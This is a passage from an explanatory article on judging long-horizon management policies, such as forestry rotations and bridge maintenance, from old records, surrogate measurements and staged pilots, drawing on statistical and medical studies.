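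The study also had advantages that a study of real records would lack. Its records came from a simulator, so the tests measured agreement with the simulator, not with a real forest. The researchers could choose which policies to store and see what both choices would have led to, whereas with a real fire they would see the result of only one. They also drew the weather from 25 past years, so a simulated century could not include a warming trend or a day hotter than any in those years. Factoring out the weather assumes that each draw is independent of the last, which would be false during a drought lasting several years.

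### What real management records lack

The behaviour policy may never have taken the actions the new policy would take. If an agency always rehabilitates a bridge component once its rating drops to 4, its records contain no components left alone at that rating. Calculating the weight for leaving one alone would require dividing by zero, and a fitted value function's estimate would only be a guess. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) notes that collecting more records under the same behaviour policy does not guarantee that the estimate will approach the truth.

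The remedy is for managers to vary their decisions somewhat. Jiang and Xie mention that companies often add a little randomness to their systems' choices so that they can use the data later. An agency could likewise choose at random where engineers consider two options equally good. Short new trials can fill some of the gaps sooner.

Records may also omit the action itself, as the Illinois bridge records apparently did with some repairs. An evaluator can't calculate a weight for an action without knowing what the managers did.

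Even complete lists of actions may omit the reasons for them. A hidden confounder is an unrecorded fact that influenced both the choice and the result. Suppose half of all stands are fertile and grow by 10 units, half are poor and grow by 5, and thinning makes no difference. Foresters thin 80% of the fertile stands and 20% of the poor ones. If the records don't show fertility, the evaluator sees that foresters thinned half of all stands and gives every thinned stand a weight of 2. Thinned stands grew by 9 on average, so the estimate for always thinning is:

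0.5 × 2 × 9 = 9

The true value is 7.5, the average for all stands. More records would not correct the error, but recording fertility would. The weights would then be 1/0.8 = 1.25 for thinned fertile stands, which make up 40% of the total, and 1/0.2 = 5 for thinned poor ones, which make up 10%:

0.4 × 1.25 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 × 5 = 7.5

Small errors of this kind can multiply over many decisions. If a hidden fact makes each ratio 10% too high, the weight is 2.6 times too large after 10 decisions and 45 times too large after 40. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) shows that even slight confounding at every decision can produce a bias that grows exponentially with the number of decisions. The paper says that almost any estimate is then open to doubt.

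They obtain more useful results when the hidden fact affects only one decision. They assume a limit on how strongly that fact could have influenced the decision, then calculate the lowest value of the new policy that is consistent with the records. In one of their simulated examples, which concerns sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, unrecorded conditions such as undiagnosed heart failure may influence whether doctors give antibiotics on arrival, but later treatment follows standard protocols. Forestry can be similar if an experienced forester chooses the species after examining the soil and others then follow written guidelines. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) develops bounds for decisions that continue indefinitely and demonstrates them on a small artificial task.

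Records may end before the outcome occurs. Importance sampling with whole-record weights needs the final result, and bridge inspection records are often too short to include it. State weights, value functions and stitching can combine short records from young and old bridges, but they depend heavily on the recorded condition to represent everything that happened to a bridge before its record began.

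### Older stands as a picture of the future

Foresters can work around short records more directly, by measuring 80-year-old stands elsewhere to predict what a newly planted stand will look like in 80 years. Ecologists call this space-for-time substitution. It gives an answer within one field season, but the answer is reliable only if the older stands started out like the new one and grew under the conditions the new one will experience.

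Pretzsch and colleagues found that forest growth in Europe has changed, which can make old records misleading. Where growth has sped up, an 80-year-old stand measured today grew more slowly for much of its life, so it may understate what a young stand will reach by that age. For Scots pine in southwestern Europe, where growth has fallen, an old stand could overstate it.

The stands may also have differed from the start. An owner might fell fertile stands early and leave poor ones to grow old, which would make growth seem to slow with age more than it really does.

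The old stands that can be measured today are also only the ones that survived. Suppose storms and insects destroy half of all stands before age 80, the destroyed stands produce nothing, and the rest hold 400 cubic metres of wood per hectare. Someone who measures only the surviving stands will predict 400 for a newly planted stand, but the average will be 200. This error would favour any policy that accepts a higher risk of loss in exchange for more timber.

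A better method is often to measure how stands of every age change over the same five years, including those that die, and to link the changes together. Sixteen five-year steps make an 80-year path. This avoids mixing in the slower growth of earlier decades, and it counts recent losses. It still assumes that the coming decades will resemble the last five years. It also shares a weakness with stitching, because a stand's measured condition may not reflect its whole history.

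Owners with old measurements can test the substitution directly. They could take stands that were 30 years old in 1996, predict their present volume from stands that were 60 then, and compare the prediction with their actual volume.

### When to refuse an estimate

Any of these methods will produce a number, even when the records contain almost no relevant evidence. A simple check is the effective sample size, which shows how many equally weighted records would be about as informative:

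effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The effective sample size for the four records in the first table is 4² / 7.4 ≈ 2.2. If 10,000 records have an effective sample size of 3, the estimate depends on about three stands, and an owner should not rely on it for an 80-year decision.

The check can miss a problem if the records that matter most are absent, because the remaining weights may look even. The evaluator should therefore also check that the weights average about 1, as they should in a large enough sample. In the example with 1,000 records and no match, they average zero. It also helps to remove the record with the largest weight and see whether the new policy still beats the old one.

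Another check is covariate balance. If the weights are right, groups that received different treatments should look alike after weighting. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (Spear, Pope and Sebire, 2026) applied this check to sepsis records of up to 18 four-hour steps, with 25 possible treatments at each step. The weights improved balance for only the first two or three steps. When the researchers reduced the choice to five fluid doses, the improvement lasted about four steps.

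Two common ways of limiting large weights made the balance look better than it was. Clipping caps the weights, and after enough steps every weight reaches the cap, which leaves the records effectively unweighted. Dividing by the sum of the weights had a similar effect because so few patients shared the same long sequence of treatments. Spear and colleagues conclude that earlier studies of AI treatment policies for sepsis are not statistically robust, although they acknowledge that the balance check itself may be too noisy for long sequences. A rotation with a decision every five years has 16 steps, about as many as the longest of these records.

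Narrow intervals can be misleading too. In *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on about 10,000 recommendations from a fashion website. They knew that the true click rate of the policy being evaluated was 0.420%. A fitted model gave an interval of 0.438% to 0.474%, which missed the true rate. Weighting methods gave intervals about 20 times as wide, which included it.

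Lee and colleagues propose a series of five checks for policies with delayed results. They designed it for marketing messages, where a purchase may come weeks later, but most of the questions also apply to forests:

1. Do the options that look best on the early measurement also do best on the late outcome?
2. Does the policy beat the best fixed option, or only a random choice?
3. Does the early measurement carry enough information to learn from, and how quickly?
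4. Do the records overlap enough with the new policy, and are the intervals calculated properly?
5. How long will it take before a real test can give an answer?

The second check revealed a misleading success. In simulated data where tailoring the message to the customer had no benefit, a tailored policy still beat random choice by 11.6% because it avoided the worse messages. Similarly, a forest policy could seem to adapt well to each stand when it has only learned to avoid one bad practice.

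The checks can rule a policy out, but passing them only qualifies it for a live test. Lee and colleagues later used their protocol to choose the early measurement for their employer's new messaging system. Several of their predictions held, but the system produced no overall business gain, apparently because the messages were too similar for the choice between them to matter much.

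## Predicting late results from early measurements

Old records contain no evidence about an action that managers never took. An owner can try the action on a few stands, but a five-year trial gives only five years of results. To learn anything about year 60, the owner needs a surrogate, an early measurement used to predict a late outcome. Cancer researchers, for instance, often judge a drug by whether tumours shrink, because measuring survival can take years.

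### Prentice's condition

A surrogate has to do more than rise and fall with the late outcome. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter condition, which Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, write as:

W ⊥ Y | S, X

W is the treatment, here whether a stand is under the new policy or the current guidelines. Y is the late outcome, S is the set of early measurements, and X is whatever was fixed before the trial, such as the soil. ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given". So if two stands have the same soil and the same height at year 5, knowing which policy each is under should not help predict its volume at year 60.

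*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) distinguishes two ways the condition can fail. In one, the treatment affects the late outcome through something other than the surrogate. For example, smaller school classes may raise pupils' later earnings partly through skills that test scores don't capture.

A surrogate can also mislead if something unrecorded affects both it and the outcome. Suppose forest stands on rich soil are 1 metre taller at year 5 and hold 20 cubic metres more wood per hectare at year 60, but the records omit soil quality. A fertiliser that adds 1 metre of height by year 5 and then washes away will appear to add the same 20 cubic metres by year 60, although it may add almost nothing.

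In the worst case, the surrogate improves while the late outcome gets worse, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Facebook. The company gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of the ranking rules that push down clickbait and other poor content. After a month these users were more active than the rest by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

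### The surrogate index, step by step

Several early measurements together can cover more of the routes from treatment to outcome than one can alone. Athey and colleagues combine them into a single prediction, the surrogate index. For a forest policy the procedure would be:

1. Take old records that include both the early measurements and the late outcome, and fit a model that predicts one from the other: μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]. The records need not show how anyone managed the stands.
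2. Run a short trial in which some stands, chosen at random, get the new policy and the rest keep the current one. Take the same early measurements.
3. Use the model to predict the late outcome of every stand in the trial.
4. Subtract the average prediction under the current policy from the average under the new one.

If the averages are 420 and 400 cubic metres per hectare, the estimated effect is 20. With a linear model, the evaluator can get the same answer by multiplying each early effect by its coefficient and adding the products. If each extra metre of height at year 5 is associated with 20 more cubic metres per hectare at year 60, and the new policy adds 1 metre, the estimate is again 20.

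The estimate is right on average if three assumptions hold:

- Unconfoundedness: W ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)) | X within the trial, where (1) and (0) mark what would happen to a stand with and without the new policy. The two groups of stands must be alike apart from recorded differences, and random assignment takes care of this.
- Surrogacy: W ⊥ Y | S, X within the trial. This is Prentice's condition.
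- Comparability: P ⊥ Y | S, X, where P shows whether a stand belongs to the trial or to the old records. A given early measurement must predict the same late outcome in both.

The records must also contain stands with early measurements like those in the trial. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) describes surrogacy and comparability as two forms of the requirement that the link between early and late results stay the same. Comparability is hard to achieve in forestry because any stand that has reached year 60 by 2026 was planted by 1966, and European growth rates have changed since then.

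The trial cannot show whether the assumptions hold, because none of its stands has reached year 60. Athey and colleagues prove that the three assumptions together have no testable implications in data of this kind. They also show that if surrogacy fails and the outcome has no natural limits, the data cannot rule out any value of the true effect. An owner can get a usable range only by assuming a limit on the effect that bypasses the surrogate. If that effect is at most 60 cubic metres in either direction, an estimate of 20 means the true effect lies between −40 and 80.

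Athey and colleagues tested their method on a Californian job-training programme from the 1980s whose long-term results were already known. In Riverside, 4,405 welfare recipients were randomly assigned to be eligible for the programme and 1,040 to be ineligible. Over nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set Riverside's late results aside and fitted their model to data on 13,725 people in three other places. Using the first six quarters of Riverside data, the model gave an estimate close to the real effect, with a standard error 35% smaller than that of the estimate from the full nine years.

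Predicting the nine-year average apparently required at least about six quarters of data. According to *Orthogonal Learner for Estimating Heterogeneous Long-Term Treatment Effects* (2026), surrogacy fails in this programme with two quarters of data, while a test does not strongly reject it with six or more. The average was also easier to predict than a final harvest, because it includes the six quarters used to predict it.

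Athey and colleagues would like researchers to build a library of surrogates that have matched long-term results, so that later programmes of the same kind can rely on them. Each entry for a forest outcome at year 60 would need a trial that had run for 60 years.

### A surrogate that misses the storms

Here is an invented failure. Old records show that an extra metre of growth by year 5 means 20 cubic metres more wood per hectare at year 60. A new policy gets that extra metre by planting a different species. The species has shallow roots, and its risk of blowing down before year 60 is 15 percentage points higher. A stand holds about 400 cubic metres at that age, so:

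- gain predicted from early growth: 20
- expected loss to storms: 0.15 × 400 = 60
- real effect: 20 − 60 = −40

The new stands are taller, as measured, and the model is accurate for the species in the records. A larger trial would only narrow the interval around 20, which is the wrong number. An extra storm risk of 5 points would cancel the gain, and five years of watching young trees would be very unlikely to reveal that risk. The owner would need other evidence, such as records of old stands of the same species that have been through severe storms.

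*When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) reports that effects which bypass the surrogate are common in practice. They are probably more common when people choose a policy for its early results. Athey and colleagues give the example of online advertising, where clicks may predict purchases while advertisements are informative. If a company switches to clickbait, it gets the clicks without the purchases. Similarly, a learning program rewarded for height at year 5 would favour any species or treatment that produced early height, including those that later did badly.

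### When the policy keeps acting

Planting a species is a single decision, so a later measurement could reflect all of the decision's effects. But a thinning policy makes a new decision every five years, and the height of a stand at year 5 cannot reflect a thinning at year 30.

*Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* explains that the usual surrogate index estimates the lasting effect of a treatment that ends with the trial. If the treatment continues after the trial and still affects the outcome, the estimate is biased. Sigerson and colleagues say the classical assumption fails by definition for a permanent change to an online service.

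*Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (Battocchi, Dillon and colleagues, 2021) describes a related problem with the old records. Suppose an extra metre at year 5 by itself adds 10 cubic metres by year 60, but past owners also fertilised their most promising stands at year 20, which added another 10. The index counts all 20 as the effect of the early metre. If the new policy never fertilises, the prediction is twice what it should be.

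One remedy is to predict in shorter steps. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* uses measurements from one period to predict those in the next while the treatment continues, and repeats this until the date of interest. In two experiments at the social network WeChat, each with more than a million users, this method's estimates had on average about 60% less bias than those from two simpler ways of extrapolating. The method requires each period's measurements to capture all the effects of earlier treatment on later results. If they omit one, the predictions can be wrong, just as linking the growth of forest stands of different ages can mislead when the measurements leave out something like compacted soil.

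### Predicting from the first tenth of the horizon

Nam, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates*, address policies that make repeated decisions and also use actions absent from the records. They first show why the problem has no general solution. Two policies could lead through the same states until the last step, where one earns 100 and the other nothing, so no early measurement could be used to distinguish them.

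They therefore assume what they call soft surrogacy. Let h be the step at which the short trial ends:

E[rewards after h | early history, new policy] = E[rewards after h | same early history, old policy]

For policies of this kind, the standard assumption would require this equality for every pair of policies, including pairs in which one policy stops treatment. Soft surrogacy requires it only for the two policies the evaluator wants to compare. For example, a new drug might help 70% of patients and the old one 50%. If patients who have improved by day 5 have the same prospects under either drug as long as treatment continues, soft surrogacy holds, even though they would relapse without treatment.

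The evaluator first uses complete histories under the old policy to fit a model that predicts the total reward from the first h steps. The evaluator then runs the new policy for h steps on a fresh group of patients, predicts each patient's total and averages the predictions. A weighted version fits the model mainly to patients treated under the old policy whose early histories resemble those of the new patients, and a doubly robust version uses weights to correct the predictions. All three estimators need the old data to cover the early histories that arise under the new policy, but not the new policy's actions.

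Nam and colleagues tested the method on two medical simulators, where they could calculate the right answer. In each, they followed 500 simulated patients under the new policy for a tenth of the full period.

The sepsis simulator runs for up to 20 steps and scores 1 for a discharge and −1 for a death. The old policy could use antibiotics and ventilation, and the new one could also use drugs that raise blood pressure. The old policy's value was −0.178 and the new one's was −0.006, a difference of about 0.17. After two steps, the estimators' reported errors were 0.03 to 0.04. Watching 500 patients for all 20 steps gave an error of 0.02, so the short trial did nearly as well. But some patients have already died or been discharged after two steps, so their results don't need to be predicted.

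The HIV simulator runs for 200 steps and is a closer match to a forest. Almost none of the reward arrives in the first 20 steps, just as a young stand earns almost nothing. The old policy was worth 337, and the new one, which replaced small drug doses with none, was worth 405. Nam and colleagues describe their predictions from the first 20 steps as accurate and report errors of 51 to 67, depending on the estimator.

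The paper labels the reported errors as squared, which would make the actual errors small, but they look like plain differences. Extrapolating the tiny early rewards gave a reported error of 404, which matches a prediction of about 1 for a policy worth 405. On this reading, the simplest estimator gave the new policy a value of about 338, almost exactly the value of the old one. It also gave values between 336 and 338 for seven other new policies, although their true values ranged from 342 to 417 or more. The weighted versions did better but still detected only about a fifth to a quarter of the improvement.

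The method seems to have worked for sepsis but mostly failed to predict the size of the benefit for HIV. The weighted versions did correctly indicate that the new HIV policy was better, which may be enough for some decisions. A forest owner would be very glad to know even that much after eight years, a tenth of an 80-year rotation. But the method needs complete 80-year records of the old policy and assumes that a young stand's prospects from year 8 on are the same under both policies.

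*Short-Long Policy Evaluation with Novel Actions* (Nam, Chandak and Brunskill, 2024) describes earlier work that used early prediction to cut the time needed to compare ways of charging lithium-ion batteries from 500 days to 16. Researchers can run many batteries to the end of their lives in the laboratory, so they have plenty of complete histories to learn from, whereas foresters have few.

### Adding back what the surrogate misses

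Saito, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, allow for effects that bypass the surrogate. They divide the expected late result into two parts:

expected late result = g(x, s) + h(x, a, s)

Here g is the surrogate effect, the part that the early measurements s can predict, and h is the action effect, which also depends on the action a. Ordinary surrogacy assumes that h is always zero. In the storm example, early growth contributes 20 through g and the choice of species contributes −60 through h.

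To estimate g, the method reweights old records by how much more often each early result would occur under the new policy. These weights vary less than ordinary importance weights, or at most as much, because different actions can lead to the same early result. A fitted model estimates h. The overall estimate is unbiased if surrogacy holds, or if the model correctly predicts the differences between actions that had the same early result.

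In simulations with moderate violations of surrogacy, Saito and colleagues' method had a squared error up to 71% lower than that of the surrogate approach. The gain was smaller on real data. In an experiment with about four million users of a music service, they used results from week 1 to predict results in week 3 for three recommendation policies. The surrogate approach's squared error was 11 to 19% higher than theirs, and a standard doubly robust estimator's was 9 to 15% higher.

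Two weeks is a very short extrapolation, and the method would not have helped the forest owner. It can learn the −60 only if the records include the new species and cover enough years to include storms. Nam and colleagues add that the method applies only to the next action, not to a long series of them. Later work addresses other limitations. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026), for instance, extends the surrogate index to cases with unrecorded confounders.

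### When the late outcome finally arrived

The best-known failure of a surrogate comes from heart medicine. In the 1980s, doctors knew that patients who had extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, and many prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. Patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed received either a placebo or one of two drugs, encainide or flecainide.

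*Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reported that after ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Deaths were more than twice as common on the drugs, even though the surrogate had improved in these patients. CAST shows that a strong correlation and a plausible mechanism are not enough to validate a surrogate, but a single case cannot show how often surrogates fail. The trial also exposed the mistake in less than two years, whereas a forest owner might need 60 to discover a similar one.

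Cancer drugs give a better idea of how often early measurements predict late results. Under accelerated approval, the US Food and Drug Administration lets companies sell a drug based on a surrogate such as tumour shrinkage, and the companies must then run trials to confirm the benefit. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 approvals from 2013 to 2017 for more than five years. For 20 of them (43%), confirmatory trials showed that patients lived longer or better. The agency converted 29 to regular approval, sometimes based on another surrogate. Ten had been withdrawn and seven were still undecided.

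The other 26 may still have been useful, because a trial can fail to detect a real benefit or may not have measured survival. But even when confirmatory trials are compulsory, a regulator can wait more than five years without learning whether a surrogate predicted the late outcome correctly. Trees take much longer to reach the late outcome than patients with advanced cancer do.

Online companies have far more cases on which to test such predictions. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, examined 1,098 new versions of Netflix's personalisation algorithms. They used 14 days of data to predict the average result over 63 days. The conclusions they drew from these predictions matched those from the full 63 days of data about 95% of the time.

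That percentage is less impressive than it sounds, because about 79% of the versions had no statistically significant effect over 63 days, so always answering "no clear effect" would have been right 79% of the time. The results for versions that would have been launched based on the surrogate are more informative. Of these, 79% were also winners over 63 days, and they included 65% of all the 63-day winners. None turned out to be significantly harmful. But the 63-day average includes the 14 days used to predict it, and most of the changes were probably small adjustments to a familiar product.

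Other comparisons over short periods are also fairly encouraging. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), surrogate index estimates were indistinguishable from estimates based on actual 18-month revenue after the first month. A policy trained directly on one to six months of revenue did not detectably beat the status quo. Participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop agreed that early and late effects seldom have opposite signs. They thought reversals were more common for changes to content quality or pricing and for aggressive attempts to raise revenue.

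The size of an effect is harder to predict than its sign. In an experiment at the music service Pandora, also described by Sigerson and colleagues, increasing advertising could have more than twice as large an effect after a year as after two months. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) compared the surrogate index with the results of nine long trials in development economics. The index underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average. Bernard, Lee and Wang suggest treating its estimates as a reasonable lower bound, but doing so in CAST would have been dangerous. Their evidence on whether the bias grows with the delay was inconclusive.

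None of these comparisons covers a delay of several decades. Surrogates have succeeded mostly when they were the same kind of outcome as the one they predicted, such as early employment for later employment, and when the treatment was similar to earlier ones. Sigerson and colleagues warn that a surrogate learned from one class of experiments can be very misleading in another. They conclude that there is no substitute for a well-run long experiment, and that even a few are valuable for checking a surrogate. They also prefer learning surrogates from experiments rather than ordinary records, but learning one from experiments takes at least as many long experiments as the surrogate has components.

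### What to measure early in forests, bridges and the climate

For timber, the obvious candidate is early height. Lambeth (1980), in *Juvenile-Mature Correlations in Pinaceae and Implications for Early Selection*, found that in pines and related trees the correlation between heights at two ages depends mainly on the ratio of the ages:

correlation ≈ 1.02 + 0.308 × ln(younger age / older age)

Extending this to year 60 gives a correlation with height at that age of about 0.25 for height at year 5 and 0.68 for height at year 20. Waiting the extra 15 years therefore gives an owner a much better surrogate, but still for height rather than harvest value. Growth measurements also don't account for tree deaths, which need their own early measurements. Foresters often use the ratio of a tree's height to its trunk diameter to judge how well it will withstand wind. For permafrost, they can measure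 ground temperature directly.

Bridge inspectors already record condition ratings, but these are a weak surrogate for lifetime cost if the new policy changes how an agency responds to them. In the old records, a rating of 4 led to high costs partly because agencies rehabilitated components at that point. A coat of paint might also improve a steel girder's appearance without stopping the damage underneath.

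The depth that road salt has reached in concrete is more promising, because salt can rust the steel inside and engineers understand how it gets there. In the simplest diffusion model, the depth grows with the square root of time. If the steel lies 5 centimetres down and salt has reached 2 centimetres after ten years, it should reach the steel about 63 years after construction. If it has reached 2.5 centimetres, it should take 40 years. A half-centimetre difference in year 10 therefore changes the prediction by over 20 years, so the measurements have to be precise. Cracks let salt in faster than the model predicts, and salt depth does not predict damage from floods or heavy lorries.

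The strongest candidate for an early measurement that predicts late results is in climate policy, where total carbon dioxide emissions predict warming. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates in *Climate Change 2021: The Physical Science Basis* that every 1,000 billion tonnes emitted causes about 0.45 °C of warming, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63 °C. A policy that avoids 100 billion tonnes should therefore prevent roughly 0.03 to 0.06 °C. The exact effect is uncertain, but if two policies differ only in their carbon dioxide emissions, the one with lower emissions will cause less warming for any value in the likely range.

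Early temperatures are a much worse surrogate than early emissions, because natural variation hides the difference between two emissions paths for years. Emissions can still mislead if a policy also changes methane or the tiny particles that reflect sunlight, or if it counts carbon stored in forests that later burn. Emissions in the first five years predict the total only if later governments keep the policy.

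## Deploying in stages when the stages are shorter than the delay

Early measurements of a new action have to come from a real trial, which can be the first stage of deployment. In a staged rollout, a forest owner applies the policy to a small part of the forest and expands it in steps, each depending on the results of the one before. Software companies often release new versions this way and find many faults within days. With an 80-year rotation and five-year stages, the forest owner would have to approve 15 expansions before felling the first stand planted under the policy.

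### What five years can and cannot show

A pilot is a good way to find operating faults. An AI policy might confuse two stands with similar names, recommend thinning where the ground is too soft for machines, or give instructions that contractors interpret differently. Foresters might overrule it so often that the pilot hardly tests it. Simulations leave out these problems unless somebody thought to include them.

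A pilot also shows early effects, such as seedling survival and planting costs, and tests the simulator's short-term predictions under the new management. Hindcasts cannot test those predictions because they cover only past management. If growth varies by 20% between plots, fewer than ten plots would probably be enough to expose an error as large as the 27% that researchers found in California.

A pilot provides much less evidence about late effects. Suppose an owner is 70% confident that a policy is sound over the full rotation. A sound policy would pass the pilot 90% of the time. A policy that fails in year 60 would still pass 80% of the time, because its young trees look healthy. After a pass, the owner's confidence should be:

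(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.72

Five years of work have raised it by about 2 percentage points. The pilot would be more informative if it measured something linked to the late failure, such as rooting depth in a species that storms might blow down.

Some effects appear only when a policy covers a large area. *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems* (Walters 1997) describes a dispute over sockeye salmon in Canada's Fraser River. Walters and a colleague wanted to reduce fishing across the whole system to see whether depleted stocks would recover. Government biologists proposed a cheaper test at one or a few spawning sites. Walters objected that a small test could not show whether the fish would recolonise abandoned sites, because recolonisation might require a large increase in their overall numbers. Pink salmon had already done something similar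 in the same river, growing from a few thousand in one upper tributary in the early 1950s to several million returning to the upper river by the late 1980s.

A small pilot of an AI forestry policy can mislead. One owner who fells trees earlier will hardly affect the price of timber, but a thousand owners who follow the same policy might all sell in the same year and lower the price.

A rare disaster is also unlikely to occur during a pilot. A storm that comes once in 50 years on average has about a 10% chance of striking within five years (1 − 0.98^5), so roughly nine in ten five-year pilots would end without one.

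### How large the pilot has to be

A common rule of thumb gives the number of plots needed in each of two groups:

plots per group ≈ 16 × (variation between plots / difference to detect)²

The 16 reflects how much error the evaluator will accept. Here the evaluator accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists (5% significance) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). These choices correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors, and the calculation doubles the result because both groups vary: 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 16. If growth varies by 20% between plots and the new policy changes it by 5%, the pilot needs:

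16 × (20/5)² = 256 plots per group

Detecting a 2.5% difference would take 1,024 plots per group. With 256 plots per group, the 95% confidence interval is about 3.5 percentage points either way, so a measured gain of 5% would be compatible with a true gain of anywhere from 1.5% to 8.5%. That result would show that the policy helps early growth, but not precisely by how much.

The rule applies to independent plots, but plots in the same stand share soil and weather. If the evaluator measures 16 plots per stand and their results have a correlation of 0.2, each group needs 1 + 15 × 0.2 = 4 times as many plots, or 1,024 plots in 64 stands. Matching similar stands before the trial can reduce the number. If matching cuts the unexplained variation from 20% to 10%, 64 independent plots per group are enough.

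Rare failures need a different calculation. Suppose a highway agency wants to show that a new maintenance policy leads to fewer than 1 failure per 1,000 bridges a year. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures in n bridge-years would be 0.999^n. The agency can rule out that rate with 95% confidence once this chance falls to 5%:

0.999^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 3,000

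The agency could collect 3,000 bridge-years by watching 600 bridges for five years. If one bridge failed, it would need about 4,700.

This works only if bridges fail independently and their risk does not rise with age. If all 600 cross the same river system, one flood could destroy many of them, so five years without a flood provide closer to five independent observations than 3,000. New bridges also provide no evidence about failures at age 40, which is roughly when the full cost of skipped maintenance appears in Moayyedi and Yang's girder model. An annual failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is also not especially low, since it gives each bridge a 7.7% chance of failing over 80 years.

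### Designing the stages

The owner should choose the pilot stands at random. If foresters choose them, they may pick fertile stands near a road, and the pilot will have the same hidden confounders as the old records. Randomising whole stands is also better than randomising small plots, because thinning one plot lets light into the next.

Some randomly chosen stands should stay under the old policy permanently. Without them, nobody can tell in year 60 whether faster growth came from the new policy or from a changing climate. The lost production is fairly small. If the new policy turns out to be 5% better and the owner keeps 10% of the forest under the old one, the whole forest produces about 0.5% less than it could have. Keeping the commitment for 80 years may be harder than accepting that loss, because each new manager will want to convert stands that appear to be under an outdated policy.

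Staggered starts help separate the effects of the policy from those of the weather. If the owner plants every pilot stand in the same spring and a drought follows, the pilot mostly shows how the policy performs under drought in the first year. If the owner instead plants five groups two years apart, the same drought affects seedlings in one group and established saplings in another.

Short stages do surprisingly little to limit irreversible harm. As in the earlier example, a new planting policy adopted everywhere at once would cover half of a forest with an 80-year rotation after 40 years. Suppose the owner instead tries it on a fifth of new plantings for five years, is satisfied, and then adopts it everywhere. After 40 years the share is:

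(5/80 × 0.2) + 35/80 = 45%

The pilot protects the owner from a policy that fails early, but hardly reduces the exposure to one that fails late. A cap reduces that exposure more. If the owner allows the policy on only half of new plantings after the pilot, the share after 40 years is 23%. The cap preserves the option to stop, but delays the benefits if the policy is good. The owner can limit that delay by applying the cap only to decisions that are hard to undo, such as the choice of species, and giving the policy more freedom over inspection dates.

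Before each stage, the owner should also register a prediction for the stands under each policy and the result that would halt the expansion. Suppose the simulator predicts that 90% of seedlings will survive, and the owner registers 80% as the minimum. If only 70% survive, the developers may blame a dry spring. The owner can check that explanation against the stands planted in the same spring under the old policy. The most useful predictions are ones that a bad policy would probably fail to meet.

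### How often managers have run such experiments

Ecologists have recommended this approach, called adaptive management, since the 1970s. In its original form, managers build models of the alternatives, find where they disagree, and choose actions partly to learn which model is right. It differs from ordinary trial and error because managers plan the comparison in advance.

Resource managers have seldom carried out adaptive management. Over 20 years, Walters, one of the method's founders, took part in 25 planning exercises for rivers and coasts. Seven led to large experiments, and only two of those had adequate controls and replication. A decade later, in *Is adaptive management helping to solve fisheries problems?* (2007), Walters counted about 100 attempts, most of which had never produced an experiment.

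Literature reviews have found similar results. *Adaptive management of biological systems* (2013) started from 1,336 articles and found 61 that explicitly claimed to carry out adaptive management. Those 61 articles described 54 projects, most of which were short, and 13 of the 54 had published monitoring data. *Lessons from an eradication under multiple constraints of an island rat population* cites a different review of 187 studies, of which 56% advocated adaptive management and fewer than 5% reported carrying it out successfully.

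Walters gives several reasons for the failures. In seven of the 25 cases, agencies kept improving their models instead of running an experiment, apparently hoping that more detail would reveal the best policy. Walters thinks this hope is mistaken, because models that fit the past equally well can predict very different results for a new policy. Staff also defended existing research programmes, and conservationists disagreed among themselves when restoring an ecosystem threatened a rare species that had done well under the old management.

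Walters considers cost, another common objection, weaker than it looks. Nuclear plants on the Hudson River draw in young fish with their cooling water. For several million dollars a year, their operators could have coordinated refuelling shutdowns to test the effect on fish stocks. Environmental groups wanted cooling towers, which could have cost as much as $1 billion. If there was even a 10% chance that a court or legislature would require the towers, refusing to experiment had an expected cost of up to $100 million.

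Long delays make experiments harder to justify. Walters notes that fish and other vertebrates seldom show their full response in less than a decade or two, so today's users bear the burden while the next generation of managers gets most of the information. At discount rates of 3% or more, such experiments rarely seem worthwhile. The problem would be worse for an 80-year rotation. The 2007 article adds that agencies lacked money for monitoring, decision makers were unwilling to admit uncertainty, and few people were willing to lead an experiment.

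### The Northwest Forest Plan

The largest attempt in forestry began in 1994, after years of conflict over logging and the northern spotted owl. The US government's Northwest Forest Plan covered about 24 million acres of federal land in Washington, Oregon and northern California, and nearly 80% of it became reserves or was already closed to most logging. The planners knew nobody had tested this strategy at such a scale, so they designated ten adaptive management areas, totaling 1.5 million acres, where managers could try alternatives and use the results to revise the plan.

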